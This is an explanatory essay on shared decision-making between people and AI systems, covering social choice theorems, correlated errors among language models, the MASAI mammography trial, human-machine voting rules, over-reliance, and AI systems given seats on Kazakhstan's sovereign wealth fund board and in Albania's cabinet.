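# Shared decision-making between humans and AI systems and the future of collective choice

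## How groups choose and what part a machine can take

Shared decision-making between people and AI systems is any arrangement in which both contribute to the same decision. For example, a radiologist may read a scan alongside a program's assessment, or a citizens' panel may vote on a statement that a language model wrote. Some of these arrangements are in daily use, while others exist only as experiments or proposals. When a whole group makes the decision, most of the difficulties are older than computers. Social choice theory, the study of rules that turn many people's preferences or judgments into one decision, has dealt with them since the eighteenth century, when Nicolas de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda defended rival voting methods in France. The American economist Kenneth Arrow gave the subject its modern form in 1951.

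### Profiles, rules and cycles

A preference profile is the list of every voter's ranking of the options. A voting rule assigns an outcome to each possible profile: a winner or, in some versions, a full collective ranking. With two options the choice of rule is easy to defend. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that majority rule is the only one that accepts every combination of votes, treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, and never moves against a changed vote, which is enough to break a tie. With three options things get harder. Take nine voters:

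| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 3 | B | C | A |
| 2 | C | A | B |

Six of the nine voters prefer A to B, seven prefer B to C, and five prefer C to A. This is a majority cycle, in which every option loses to some other option, so none beats all the rest. The inconsistency comes from combining the rankings, since each voter's own ranking is consistent.

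In a cycle, whoever sets the order of the votes can pick the winner. If A faces B first, A wins that vote but then loses to C. If B faces C first, A wins the final vote, and if C faces A first, B wins it. Other rules avoid the cycle but give different results. Plurality, which counts only first choices, elects A with four votes. The Borda count gives two points for a first place, one for a second and none for a third, so A and B tie with ten points each and C gets seven.

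It is less clear how often real electorates produce cycles. Cycles would be common in large electorates if every profile were equally likely, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, even small systematic departures from that assumption can make them much rarer. The Scottish economist Duncan Black showed that majorities never cycle if the options lie along a line, as tax rates do, and each voter likes an option less the further it is from their favourite. With an odd number of voters, the median voter's favourite then beats every other option. The nine voters don't meet Black's condition, because each of the three options is some voter's last choice, and under that condition the middle option would be nobody's last choice.

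### Two impossibility theorems

Arrow asked whether some cleverer rule could escape all this. He required five things of a rule that turns profiles into collective rankings:

- Universal domain: the rule accepts every logically possible profile of complete and consistent rankings.
- Ordering: the collective ranking is always complete and free of cycles.
- Weak Pareto principle: if every voter strictly prefers x to y, the collective ranking puts x above y.
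- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the collective ranking of x against y depends only on how the voters rank x against y.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no voter whose strict preferences always prevail, whatever everyone else wants.

Arrow's theorem is that for a finite group of two or more voters and three or more options, no rule satisfies all five.

No rule for combining individual rankings alone into a group ranking is fully satisfactory for every possible group. Each familiar rule lacks some desirable property. Pairwise majority voting can fail to produce a consistent ranking. The Borda count violates independence, since moving a third option up or down on one ballot can reverse the order of the two leaders. A rule may still work well for the rankings a given group actually has. The theorem also assumes that ballots contain only rankings. The economist Amartya Sen argued for richer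 inputs, such as measures of welfare that can be compared between people, which remove the impossibility. Language models can collect more than rankings because people can explain their views to them at length, but someone still has to justify comparing one person's strength of feeling with another's.

In the 1970s Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite separately proved a companion result about dishonest ballots. A rule is strategy-proof if nobody, on any profile, can gain by misreporting their preferences. Under the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, no rule is strategy-proof if it accepts every possible profile, always names exactly one winner, lets each of at least three options win on some profile, and has no dictator.

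For example, suppose the nine voters use the Borda count, and A and B tie at ten points, with ties broken in favour of B. One of the four voters who rank A first now submits the ballot A, C, B instead of A, B, C. B drops to nine points, C rises to eight, and A wins with ten, as that voter wanted. The voter is pivotal, meaning that this one ballot changes the outcome given how the others voted.

Gibbard and Satterthwaite did not show that chances to gain from a false ballot are frequent or easy to use. A manipulator has to know a lot about how everyone else votes, and under some rules finding the best false ballot is computationally intractable in the worst case. These obstacles protect elections among people who are busy and poorly informed, but they may offer less protection once software with good polling data fills in the ballots.

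### Questions with a right answer

The nine voters want different things, and none of them is wrong about anything. Other group decisions have a correct answer before anyone votes, such as whether a scan shows a tumour or whether the accused committed the crime. Many decisions mix the two. When a parliament moves money to hospitals, it has to judge what the money will achieve and what is worth achieving. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* recounts that philosophers disagree on whether questions of value have correct answers at all.

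In 1785, Condorcet gave an argument for majority rule on questions that have a correct answer. Suppose there are two possible answers, one of them correct, and an odd number of voters. Each voter is right with the same probability p, greater than one half but less than one, and their judgments are independent given the truth. The majority is then more likely to be right than any single voter, and its probability of being right approaches 1 as the group grows. This result is known as Condorcet's jury theorem.

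If each of three voters has a 0.6 chance of being right, the majority is right when all three are right (0.6³ = 0.216) or exactly two are (3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432). These add up to 64.8%, a modest gain over a single voter's 60%. With 101 such voters, the chances of getting 51 to 101 correct votes add up to about 97.9%. If each of the 101 were right only 40% of the time, the majority would be right about 2% of the time.

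Independence is the harder premise to meet. It requires that, given the correct answer, one voter's error doesn't make another's more or less likely. Real voters share newspapers, schooling and evidence, so one misleading document can mislead many of them. Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann allowed for this in a 2013 version of the theorem, in which each voter's probability of being right is above one half when the shared facts point the right way and below one half when they mislead. The group's accuracy still rises as it grows, but only towards a ceiling equal to the probability that the facts are helpful plus half the probability that they are neutral.

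### Why a hundred copies may count as one vote

Copies of a single AI model are close to the extreme case. If a model is right 90% of the time on five yes-or-no questions in eight, but only 10% of the time on the other three because it has learned something false, its average accuracy is 60%, like that of the voters above. Taking the majority of 101 answers from the model to each question removes random slips but not systematic mistakes. The majority is practically always right on the first group of questions and practically always wrong on the second, so its accuracy is 62.5%, lower than that of a majority of three independent voters.

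Statisticians express this as an effective number of votes, N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ), where N is the number of votes and ρ is the average correlation between two voters' errors. The effective number falls from N when ρ = 0 to one when ρ = 1. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) measured ρ for 15 openly available models on quantities that can only be estimated. Across 2.5 million answers, the median correlation between two answers from the same model was 0.906. At that correlation, the formula gives about 1.1 effective votes for 30 copies of a model, and about the same for 100.

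Averaging thirty answers reduced the error by a median of 1.7% compared with a single answer. If the answers had scattered evenly around the truth on each question, averaging would have reduced it by at least 74%. Three rounds of debate brought the copies into near agreement but did not change their shared error. The models had at most 72 billion parameters, ran with their thinking modes switched off, and gave estimates rather than votes, so the figure of 1.1 may not carry over to the strongest current systems. The mechanism probably does carry over, because it occurs whenever a model makes the same mistakes each time.

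*Model Capability Dominates* (2026) reports that one obvious remedy, giving each copy a different reasoning strategy, failed in competition mathematics. Panels of different models do better than panels of copies, but by less than one might hope. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate logically, and took the majority view of 100 human annotators as the correct answer. The nine votes were worth about 2.2 independent ones. The panel was right on 72.0% of items and its best single member on 71.8%, while independent judges with the same error patterns would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong about one time in eleven. Some of those errors may be defensible readings, because Kohli deliberately included many sentences on which people disagree.

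Better models may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more strongly correlated among accurate models, and among models that share a developer or base architecture. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models, ranging from small ones to the best available in June 2026. On a mathematics benchmark, there were 17 questions out of 330 that no model answered correctly, more than twice as many as the correlations between pairs of models would predict. A vote can only select an answer that at least one model gave, so no vote among the 67 could have exceeded about 95% accuracy. However, 17 is a small count, and a faulty answer key would also make every model appear wrong.

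### Five roles for a machine

A machine can advise the people who decide, draft the options, represent a particular person, vote in its own right, or decide subject to a human veto. These roles can be divided more finely. *Agora* (2026), a paper on a system for teaching people to find consensus, cites a list of eleven uses within citizens' assemblies alone. The coarser division is useful because it shows who has the power to change the outcome.

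An adviser, such as the software that gives radiologists a second opinion on breast scans, has no vote, so formally only people's preferences count. But it changes the outcome to the extent that people follow it, and if many voters consult the same adviser, their judgments are no longer independent. In one classical model, each voter copies an opinion leader with some probability. Suppose the 101 voters, who are each right 60% of the time, have an adviser that is right 90% of the time. If each voter copies the adviser half the time and otherwise judges alone, individual accuracy rises from 60% to 75%, but the majority's accuracy falls from 98% to 90% because the group now goes wrong whenever the adviser does.

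Consulting several advisers raises a different problem, which is how to interpret their disagreement. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) calculated in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* that with twenty independent advisers, each right 90% of the time, at least two dissent in about 61% of cases, even though the majority is almost certain to be right. A panel that is unanimously wrong looks just as reassuring as one that is unanimously right, and shared errors can make this more common than it would be if the advisers were independent.

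The Habermas Machine is an AI mediator, a system that drafts statements or options for a group of people to judge. The people still vote, but the nine-voter example shows that their votes may decide little, because the winner depends on which options the system offers. A wins if the choice is between A and B, B wins if it is between B and C, and C wins if it is between C and A. The important questions are whose opinions went into the draft and whether the group can add an option or send the draft back.

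Mediators also leave participants with the work of reading, writing and returning as the discussion moves on, as *Habermolt* (2026) points out. An AI representative takes over that work by speaking, ranking or voting on behalf of one particular person. *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (2025) investigates how to train one. The preference profile then becomes a set of predictions. *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (2025) deals with subjective decisions that have no true answer. For these decisions, only the represented person can check whether the prediction is right. A developer whose model represents a million people could shift a million ballots with one small bias. Rousseau would have objected to AI representatives because he denied that anyone can represent another person's will.

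Deep Knowledge Ventures, an investment firm in Hong Kong, announced in 2014 that a program named VITAL would have a seat on its board, which would make it a voter in its own right. On a factual question, the case for giving a machine a vote rests on its accuracy, and is weaker if its errors are correlated with those of other voters. When the question is what the group wants, it is unclear whether the machine's vote expresses the wishes of its owner, its developer or the machine itself. Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey showed that when some voters have more at stake than others, total benefit is greatest if each vote's weight is proportional to the voter's stake. By that rule, a machine with nothing at stake gets a weight of zero, while a digital mind, a possible future AI system with experiences or interests of its own, would get more. Equal votes make sense only while nobody can manufacture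 voters. For example, in the contest that C wins over A by five to four, adding two copies of a machine that prefers A would reverse the result.

In its automatic mode, the Patriot air-defence system engages incoming missiles unless an operator stops it, so the machine decides and a human holds a veto. A veto lets the human block an option but not choose another. Suppose the human prefers A to B and B to C, and refusing the machine's proposal leads to C. If the machine proposes B, the human will accept it, although A was possible and better. Much of the power therefore belongs to whoever sets the machine's objective and whoever decides what happens after a refusal. The human's share depends on having the time and information to use the veto.

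A group that gives an AI system any of these roles also accepts the decisions its developers made in building it. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) treat a deployed AI system as a social choice function, a rule that maps the preferences of the people it affects to how it behaves. They discuss the points at which those people could have a say, from whether to build the system at all to the choice of data, labels and training objectives, and note that a few people usually decide these matters centrally.

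### Good results and legitimate procedures

People can judge a shared decision by its result or by how it was reached. The second standard concerns legitimacy, which gives even those who lost a reason to accept the decision. Philosophers disagree about how far legitimacy depends on results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) distinguishes instrumentalists, who hold that only the quality of outcomes matters, from pure proceduralists, who hold that only the procedure does. Many philosophers combine the two views.

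David Estlund argued against proceduralists that flipping a coin is also fair, so fairness alone cannot explain why a vote is better. Thomas Christiano answers that democracy publicly treats people as equals, a kind of fairness that a coin flip does not offer. John Rawls and Jeremy Waldron objected that the utilitarian version of instrumentalism will convince those who gain from the calculation but offers no argument to those who lose by it.

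Accurate AI systems give new force to the old proposal that those who know best should rule. Estlund accepts that some people judge better than others but rejects the proposal, because nobody can establish beyond reasonable doubt who those people are, and the people shut out could rightly object. An AI system with a graded record on thousands of medical scans comes closer to establishing that it judges well than any politician has. But such a record is possible only where answers can be graded, which excludes much of politics.

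Cristina Lafont's objection would hold even if the machine were always right. She argues that democracy is legitimate because it respects each citizen's equal political authority and justifies decisions to each of them, and that treating citizens as sources of information about a correct answer misses this. In her view, they have no duty to defer blindly once someone else has found the answer. This argument has little force for a patient, who mainly needs the scan read correctly, but more for a board member who loses five to four when one of the five votes is a machine's. That member may accept that the machine is usually right and still ask what entitled it to vote.

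## Radiologists and AI reading the same scans

Breast screening is the best-measured case of a decision that people share with a machine. Each reading of a scan is either right or wrong, and follow-up eventually reveals most mistakes. European programmes already make this a small group decision, in which two radiologists read every mammogram and send difficult cases to a meeting. In the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial, researchers in southwest Sweden randomly assigned 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022 to either this standard procedure or one that included an AI system.

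### Who decided what

In the AI group, a commercial program called Transpara gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, 7.2% of the total. In double reading, the second radiologist could see the first one's assessment, according to Lång, Josefsson and colleagues' interim report on the first 80,000 women, *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening*. Even the standard procedure therefore did not meet the jury theorem's assumption that judgments are independent.

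Radiologists knew a scan's score when they read it. On scans scoring 8 or more, the program also marked suspicious spots, and radiologists were told to switch these marks on only after reading the scan without them. For the riskiest 1% of scans, they were told to recall the woman for further tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. The radiologists always decided whether to recall her.

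People made every decision about what happened to the woman, but the AI system alone determined how many of them read her scan. No radiologist reviewed that assignment. If a scan that scored 4 showed a tumour, only one person had a chance to notice it, rather than two as before.

The researchers wanted the scores to influence the radiologists, an effect that Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) call a "beneficial bias" in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*. Radiologists who know that cancer is rare among low scores and common among the highest should raise fewer false alarms in the first group and miss fewer cancers in the second.

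### What the trial found

| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Scan readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Radiologists with AI support found 29% more cancers per woman screened, with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms. The researchers did not measure how many hours the radiologists spent reading scans.

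The trial's main outcome was the rate of cancers that appear between screenings, because these tend to be more dangerous and include those that screening missed. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports that the rate was 12% lower with AI, with a confidence interval from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. This ruled out a rise of more than 20%, as the trial was designed to do, but did not establish a fall. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. Specificity, the share of healthy women correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups.

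Radiologists with AI found 76 more cancers at screening, but the published rates imply only about 11 fewer cancers between screenings, with about 82 in the AI group and 93 in the other. Randomisation should have given both groups similar numbers of tumours, so many of the extra cancers found with AI would probably have been found at a later screening or would never have caused harm. Finding a tumour early may save a life, but treating a harmless one hurts the patient without any benefit. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the lowest-grade tumours confined to the milk ducts, which is reassuring, but the balance of benefit and harm will only become clear in later screening rounds.

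The radiologists often overruled the AI, recalling only 38.9% of the women whose scans it had put in the highest-risk group. In the interim data, they recalled 189 of 490 such women, and 136 of the 189 had cancer. Recalling the other 301 could have raised false alarms by almost half. Lång and colleagues conclude that it is important that radiologists make the final decision.

That conclusion goes a little beyond the evidence, because the trial had no group in which the AI system decided alone. In another Swedish study, Karin Dembrower and colleagues at the Karolinska Institute found that AI alone and AI with one radiologist both performed about as well as two radiologists, according to the radiology news site AuntMinnie. MASAI also involved a single reading centre, one make of scanner, one AI program and mostly experienced radiologists, so its figures may not apply to a clinic with junior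 staff.

### One person, one machine and a tie-breaker

Radiologists in MASAI saw the machine's score before they judged the scans. The alternative is for the person and the machine to judge separately and to combine their answers by a rule. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) study one such rule in *The hybrid confirmation tree*. A person and a machine each answer a yes-or-no question without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person decides.

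Let each person be right with probability h and the machine with probability a, all independently. The group reaches the right answer in three ways:

- The first person and the machine are both right: ha.
- The first person is right, the machine is wrong, and the second person is right: h²(1 − a).
- The first person is wrong, the machine is right, and the second person is right: (1 − h)ah.

The sum is h² + 2h(1 − h)a. If a person's accuracy h is 0.7 and the machine's accuracy a is 0.8, this gives 0.49 + 0.336 = 0.826. Replacing the machine with a third person sets a equal to h and lowers the result to 0.784. So the tree is more accurate than a vote of three people exactly when the machine is more accurate than a person. It also needs fewer human judgments, averaging 1.38 per case, against 2.42 for three people who stop as soon as two agree.

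The comparison with the machine alone is less flattering. The tree departs from the machine's answer only when both people contradict it. This corrects an error with probability (1 − a)h² and introduces one with probability a(1 − h)². The people therefore do more harm than good once

a > h² / (h² + (1 − h)²).

The right-hand side is the probability that two independent people who agree are right. For h = 0.7 it is 0.49/0.58, or about 0.845. A machine that is right 80% of the time becomes more accurate when its judgment is combined with theirs, but one that is right 90% of the time drops to 86.8%. The threshold rises as the people become more accurate, reaching about 0.988 at h = 0.9.

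### Real judgments and shared mistakes

Berger and colleagues tested the tree on six existing sets of human judgments. In two, dermatologists had diagnosed skin cancer from different kinds of image. In the other four, online participants had identified deepfake videos (one set), predicted whether defendants would be arrested again (one set), and forecast world events (two sets). In all six, the tree was more accurate than a three-person vote, by 2.3 to 10.4 percentage points, and needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgments. It also beat votes of fifteen people, but the machine alone was more accurate than the tree in all six sets.

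This is surprising for the arrest predictions, where the machine was a simple statistical formula that used only a defendant's age and number of earlier crimes. The formula was only slightly more accurate than the participants. If its errors had been independent of theirs, the tree should have been clearly more accurate than the formula.

However, the errors were correlated. In five of the six sets, people resembled one another more than they resembled the machine, so the tie-breaker tended to repeat the first person's mistake. In the sixth, the arrest data, people resembled the machine slightly more. Berger and colleagues represent this correlation with the copying model used earlier for voters and an opinion leader. The table applies the model to h = 0.7 and a = 0.8. In the second row, each additional person copies the first person's answer half the time. In the third row, the machine copies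 the first person's answer half the time and is 90% accurate otherwise, which keeps its average accuracy at 80%.

| Shared errors | Confirmation tree | Three people voting | Machine alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.6% | 78.4% | 80% |
| Among the people | 76.3% | 72.1% | 80% |
| Between the first person and the machine | 78.4% | 78.4% | 80% |

Either kind of dependence is enough to make the tree less accurate than the machine alone. When people share errors, their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right, and the accuracy above which the machine does better alone falls from 0.845 to about 0.753. When the first person and the machine share errors, they agree on wrong answers, so nobody calls the tie-breaker.

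Berger and colleagues tested the rule by recombining old answers, so nobody worked under it. In four of the six sets, the people were not specialists, and the language model in one forecasting set dates from June 2024. The tree would do worse in the comparison if the machines were stronger, but it might do better if the people were specialists.

### People, machines and pairs

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone reviewed earlier experiments of this kind in a 2024 meta-analysis, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. According to Berger and colleagues, they found that people working with AI often did worse than the better of the two would have done alone. The experiments predate today's systems, but there is reason to expect the pattern to persist, because as machines improve and people do not, more tasks will pass the threshold beyond which human votes reduce accuracy. MASAI does not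 contradict this, because it showed that radiologists do better with AI than without it, which is an easier test than doing better than the AI system alone.

*The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025) reports that in open-ended diagnosis, a Microsoft system called MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed up to 85% of difficult published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 19.9% for the 21 doctors in the comparison group. However, The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* points out that these doctors were generalists who had to work without search engines, textbooks or colleagues.

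The comparison did not test a doctor working with the system. The confirmation tree, applied to the comparison's figures, would be right in at most about a third of cases, because a doctor who rarely finds the diagnosis unaided would decide nearly every disagreement. This makes poor use of doctors, who may well recognise a rare disease on a list even if they would never have thought of it, or rule it out from the patient's history.

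### When the machine's answer comes first

Donahue, Gollapudi and Kollias (2023) model this use of a list in *When Are Two Lists Better than One?*. An algorithm ranks n options and shows its top k to a person, who picks one. With k = 1 the algorithm decides alone, and with k = n the person does. Both rank the options imperfectly. Donahue and colleagues prove that a person and an algorithm of equal accuracy can do strictly better together than either does alone if their rankings are independent.

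In a model with three possible diagnoses, a doctor and an algorithm each rank the diagnoses, and each additional pair in the wrong order makes a ranking half as likely. Each puts the right diagnosis first 57.1% of the time. If the algorithm removes its last choice and the doctor picks from the remaining two, the final choice is right 59.9% of the time. The algorithm rarely ranks the right diagnosis last, so this step usually removes a wrong option that the doctor might have chosen.

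Strong enough anchoring removes the gain. In the model, a weight between 0 and 1 measures how strongly the algorithm's order pulls the person's own. At a weight of 0.5, the pair in this example is right 53.8% of the time. At a weight of 1, the doctor follows the algorithm's order as the truth, apart from random slips, and the pair is right 47.6% of the time. Donahue and colleagues find that an anchored person always makes the pair worse, though in the three-diagnosis example a faint pull is harmless, and the benefit disappears at a weight between 0.2 and 0.25.

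MASAI looks like a counterexample, since its radiologists saw the score first and still found more cancers. The difference may be that a risk score gives radiologists new information but leaves them to decide what the scan shows, whereas a ranked list proposes an answer. Other screening studies have kept the judgments separate. In *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, for example, radiologists learned the AI result only at the meeting to discuss suspicious scans. Hernström and colleagues note that two studies that added AI to a single radiologist's reading found only 4% to 5% more cancers, and suggest that access to the scores during reading may partly explain their own larger gain. The studies also used different software, so this explanation remains a guess.

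A more ordinary danger is that people stop checking. In the interim MASAI data, radiologists found six cancers among 30,464 scans that scored 1 to 7, or one in about 5,000. At 50 scans an hour, the pace Lång and colleagues assume, a radiologist would read such scans for about a hundred hours to find one cancer, and their attention would very likely slip at times.

*The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) offers a theory of how this develops. Users can choose among five strategies, from working through the machine's reasoning themselves to accepting its output by default. They switch strategies according to how much they trust the machine, how many errors they notice and how much effort checking takes. A user who checks less also notices fewer errors, so trust can keep rising even if the machine doesn't improve.

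Hila describes a prisoner's dilemma among many users. Each does best by skipping the checks while everyone else does them, but all are worse off if nobody checks than if everybody does. Once most people delegate, careful users fall behind on output and come under pressure to delegate too, which Hila calls lock-in. Hila gives no data, and the payoffs fit some workplaces better than others. A screening programme can find out what its readers missed by comparing its decisions with a cancer registry, whereas an office that circulates unchecked reports may never learn what it missed.

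Lång and colleagues saw no sign of harmful over-reliance on AI in MASAI, because false alarms did not increase. That result only rules out over-reliance that leads radiologists to recall too many women. Over-reliance could also lead them to dismiss scans with low AI scores too readily, which would increase cancers found between screenings, but those did not increase significantly either. However, the radiologists rolled a die before each session to decide which group's scans to read, so they regularly practised without AI. Routine use would end that practice, and Lång and colleagues warn that reliance could grow over time.

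### Reasons for a human final say

If the first person in the confirmation tree skips the check and copies the machine, the two always agree, and the result is only as accurate as the machine. This lowers accuracy from 82.6% to 80% for a machine that is right 80% of the time, but raises it from 86.8% to 90% for one that is right 90% of the time. Above the threshold, copying the machine is therefore more accurate than checking carefully, and it is hard to see why anyone should pay for a human check that only copies. Any case for keeping the final say with humans there has to rest on something other than average accuracy.

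A missed tumour is usually worse than an unnecessary recall, and an accuracy figure that counts them equally does not reflect this. But this difference does not favour people over machines, since a screening programme can make the machine more or less cautious by changing the score at which it recommends recall. In Berger and colleagues' data, the tree offered the same range of trade-offs as the machine alone but performed worse.

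A better reason to keep human readers is that the machine may fail. A new scanner or a software update could damage a system that did well in trials. Suppose the machine is normally right 90% of the time but sometimes drops to 50% without anyone noticing. Adding two people who are each right 70% of the time lowers accuracy by 3.2 percentage points when the machine is working normally and raises it by 20 when it fails. Adding them therefore improves overall accuracy only if the machine is in its failed state for more than about 14% of cases. A programme that let a machine fail that often would have worse problems, and regular audits of a sample of scans should catch most failures sooner and at less cost. Lång and colleagues say that any clinic using such a system needs to monitor it. Audits require people who can still read scans, which is an argument for keeping radiologists in practice even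 if they do not decide every case.

Berger and colleagues also cite accountability, the European Union's AI Act and patients' preference for human judgment. These are real constraints, but laws can change, and a hospital can take responsibility for a machine's errors as it already does for faulty equipment. A signature from someone who had no time to look at the scan provides little accountability. Patients' preferences deserve more weight, though patients may choose differently once they know that the human check makes a missed cancer more likely.

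The strongest case for human authority is in deciding how many false alarms are worth accepting to find one more cancer, which cannot be determined from the images. In the MASAI trial, radiologists with AI support raised 772 false alarms and found 338 cancers. The women who bear the risks of both false alarms and missed cancers have a claim to a say in whether that balance is right. They could have that say when a programme sets its recall threshold, without anyone overruling the AI on individual scans.

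## An AI system on a company board and another in a cabinet

In the autumn of 2025, two governments gave AI systems formal offices. Kazakhstan put a system called SKAI on the board of its sovereign wealth fund, with a vote of its own. Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, named another, Diella, as minister for public procurement. In breast screening, the software had no formal say over recalls, and a cancer registry could later show who had been right. Neither the fund's board nor Albania's cabinet has an equivalent record. Nobody has run a trial of either system, so the evidence consists of laws, voting arithmetic and official announcements.

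### A director that the fund itself operates

The fund, Samruk-Kazyna, manages Kazakhstan's national companies and has $96 billion in assets, according to Kemelova (2026), in *Zhenis Kassymbek Appointed Head of Samruk Kazyna*. The government is its only shareholder and elects the board, which the prime minister chairs. SKAI joined on 26 September 2025, the day after a former presidential aide left the board. The fund presented the system to President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev a few days later, and its announcement, Samruk-Kazyna's *First in the Region* (2025), described an independent digital director with voting rights. The vote would cover strategic, financial and governance decisions, as Marabai (2025) reported in *Your country’s sovereign wealth fund, decided by a machine?*

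SKAI runs on Alem LLM, a Kazakh language model. A release from the Prime Minister of Kazakhstan, *Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (2025), adds that the fund uploaded all board documents since 2008 and trained SKAI on them. Training could mean changing the model or giving it an archive to search. Either way, much of SKAI's guidance on what makes a good decision comes from the board's own past decisions, so its errors may well be correlated with the other directors'.

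Kazakhtelecom, a company in the fund's portfolio, hosts SKAI on its supercomputer. Samruk-Kazyna's 2025 annual report, *Годовой Отчет за 2025 год*, also uses the name SKAI for a family of office assistants. These cover seven areas, including procurement, finance and risk, and the fund plans to merge them into one. The fund therefore develops and operates a member of the board that oversees it.

The fund's rules for human directors are meant to prevent this sort of overlap. The chairman of the Management Board, who runs the fund day to day, may not chair the board of directors or sit on its committees, according to Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors*. Directors must declare conflicts of interest and may not vote where they have one. It is unclear who would declare a conflict for SKAI when the board discusses Kazakhtelecom.

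At its first meeting, in October 2025, SKAI reported that the fund's purchases from domestic producers came to 721 billion tenge over nine months, up 75% from 411 billion a year earlier. The government's release also lists 7,227 contracts with 497 producers, compared with 414 contracts with 516 producers in 2024. The 2024 figures look odd because they show fewer contracts than producers. A director might have queried them, though the error may have been in the release and not in what SKAI supplied.

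Supplying figures is ordinary staff work and doesn't require a vote. International Holding Company in Abu Dhabi gave its own system, Aiden Insight, a seat as a non-voting observer, according to Fergana, a news agency that covers Central Asia. The release on SKAI's first meeting mentions its voting rights but doesn't report any vote it cast. The annual report's appendix on digitalisation counts six board meetings in which SKAI took part but records no votes by it either.

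### What one vote in eight is worth

Vyacheslav Polovinko, a media analyst, played down SKAI's vote in an interview with Fergana as only one of several. One vote can still matter a good deal, depending on whether it is independent of the others.

Samruk-Kazyna lists eight board members at the end of 2025, including SKAI. A stock exchange notice, KASE's *Composition of SWF Samruk-Kazyna's Board of Directors changed* (2026), also gives eight after a change in April 2026. The following calculation assumes that all eight members vote, that a proposal needs five votes to pass, and that the chair has no casting vote.

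If each of the other seven members is as likely to vote for a proposal as against it, their votes can fall in 2⁷ = 128 equally likely ways. A member is pivotal when exactly four of those seven are in favour, which happens in 35 of the 128 cases, or 27.3%.

Now suppose SKAI always votes with the chair, who in effect has two votes. The other six people can vote in 64 ways, and the chair is pivotal when three or four of them are in favour. That makes 20 + 15 = 35 cases, or 54.7%. Any other person is pivotal in two situations:

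- The chair and two of the remaining five people are in favour (10 cases).
- The chair is against and four of the remaining five are in favour (5 cases).

Together these make 15 cases out of 64, or 23.4%.

| Board | Chair is pivotal | Each other person is pivotal |
|---|---|---|
| Seven people without SKAI, four votes needed | 31.3% | 31.3% |
| SKAI votes independently | 27.3% | 27.3% |
| SKAI always votes yes | 31.3% | 31.3% |
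| SKAI copies the chair half the time | 41.0% | 25.4% |
| SKAI always votes with the chair | 54.7% | 23.4% |

A casting vote on ties would also raise the chair's figure from 27.3% to 54.7%, the same increase the chair gets from an obedient SKAI. An SKAI that approved everything would be nearly harmless by comparison, because four of the seven people would again be enough to pass a proposal.

The calculation is the same whoever SKAI follows. Polovinko expects that people will write SKAI's prompts and keep them secret. If the fund's management writes them and SKAI's answers match management's wishes, the 54.7% goes to the head of the Management Board, who is also a director. The prime minister then drops to 23.4%, the same as the other directors.

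Under the assumed rule, SKAI cannot pass a proposal that most of the people on the board oppose, because any five votes include at least four of the seven people. But it can block a proposal that most of them support. If four people vote in favour and three against, a vote against from SKAI produces a tie, and the proposal fails.

This could matter to the four independent directors. In the summer of 2025 they sat on a board of seven and could have outvoted the prime minister, the president's aide and the fund's chief executive by four to three. On a board of eight, their four votes are one short of a majority. The fund first called SKAI independent too, but its later list of independent directors includes only the four people.

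The percentages describe what a voting rule allows, not how this board behaves. The government elects all the directors and they read the same papers, so they probably agree on most matters. When a vote is unanimous, no director is pivotal. The membership may also change soon. Kemelova reports that on 1 December 2026 the government appointed a new head of the Management Board, and Tokayev criticised the fund's ineffective boards of directors and ordered a package of reforms within a month.

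### Whether the law allows it

Kazakhstan's law on joint-stock companies allows only natural persons (human beings) to be directors. According to *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors*, a law firm's briefing for investors (Ospanov, 2025), the fund Samruk-Kazyna answered an association of minority shareholders on this point by citing the special law that governs the fund. Under that law, the board consists of a chair and members elected by the sole shareholder, the government. Ospanov replies that this provision covers only who elects the directors, not who is eligible. Ospanov's reading seems better, because the fund's reading would also let the government elect a company as a director, which Kazakhstan's ordinary company law does not allow.

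Ospanov does not dispute SKAI's appointment but asks whether it exposes the board's decisions to challenge in court. Directors may not delegate their functions, but SKAI needs people to upload its papers, configure its part in the meeting and sign for it when the board votes in writing. A court might regard that as delegation. It is also unclear whether SKAI's ballot counts towards the quorum.

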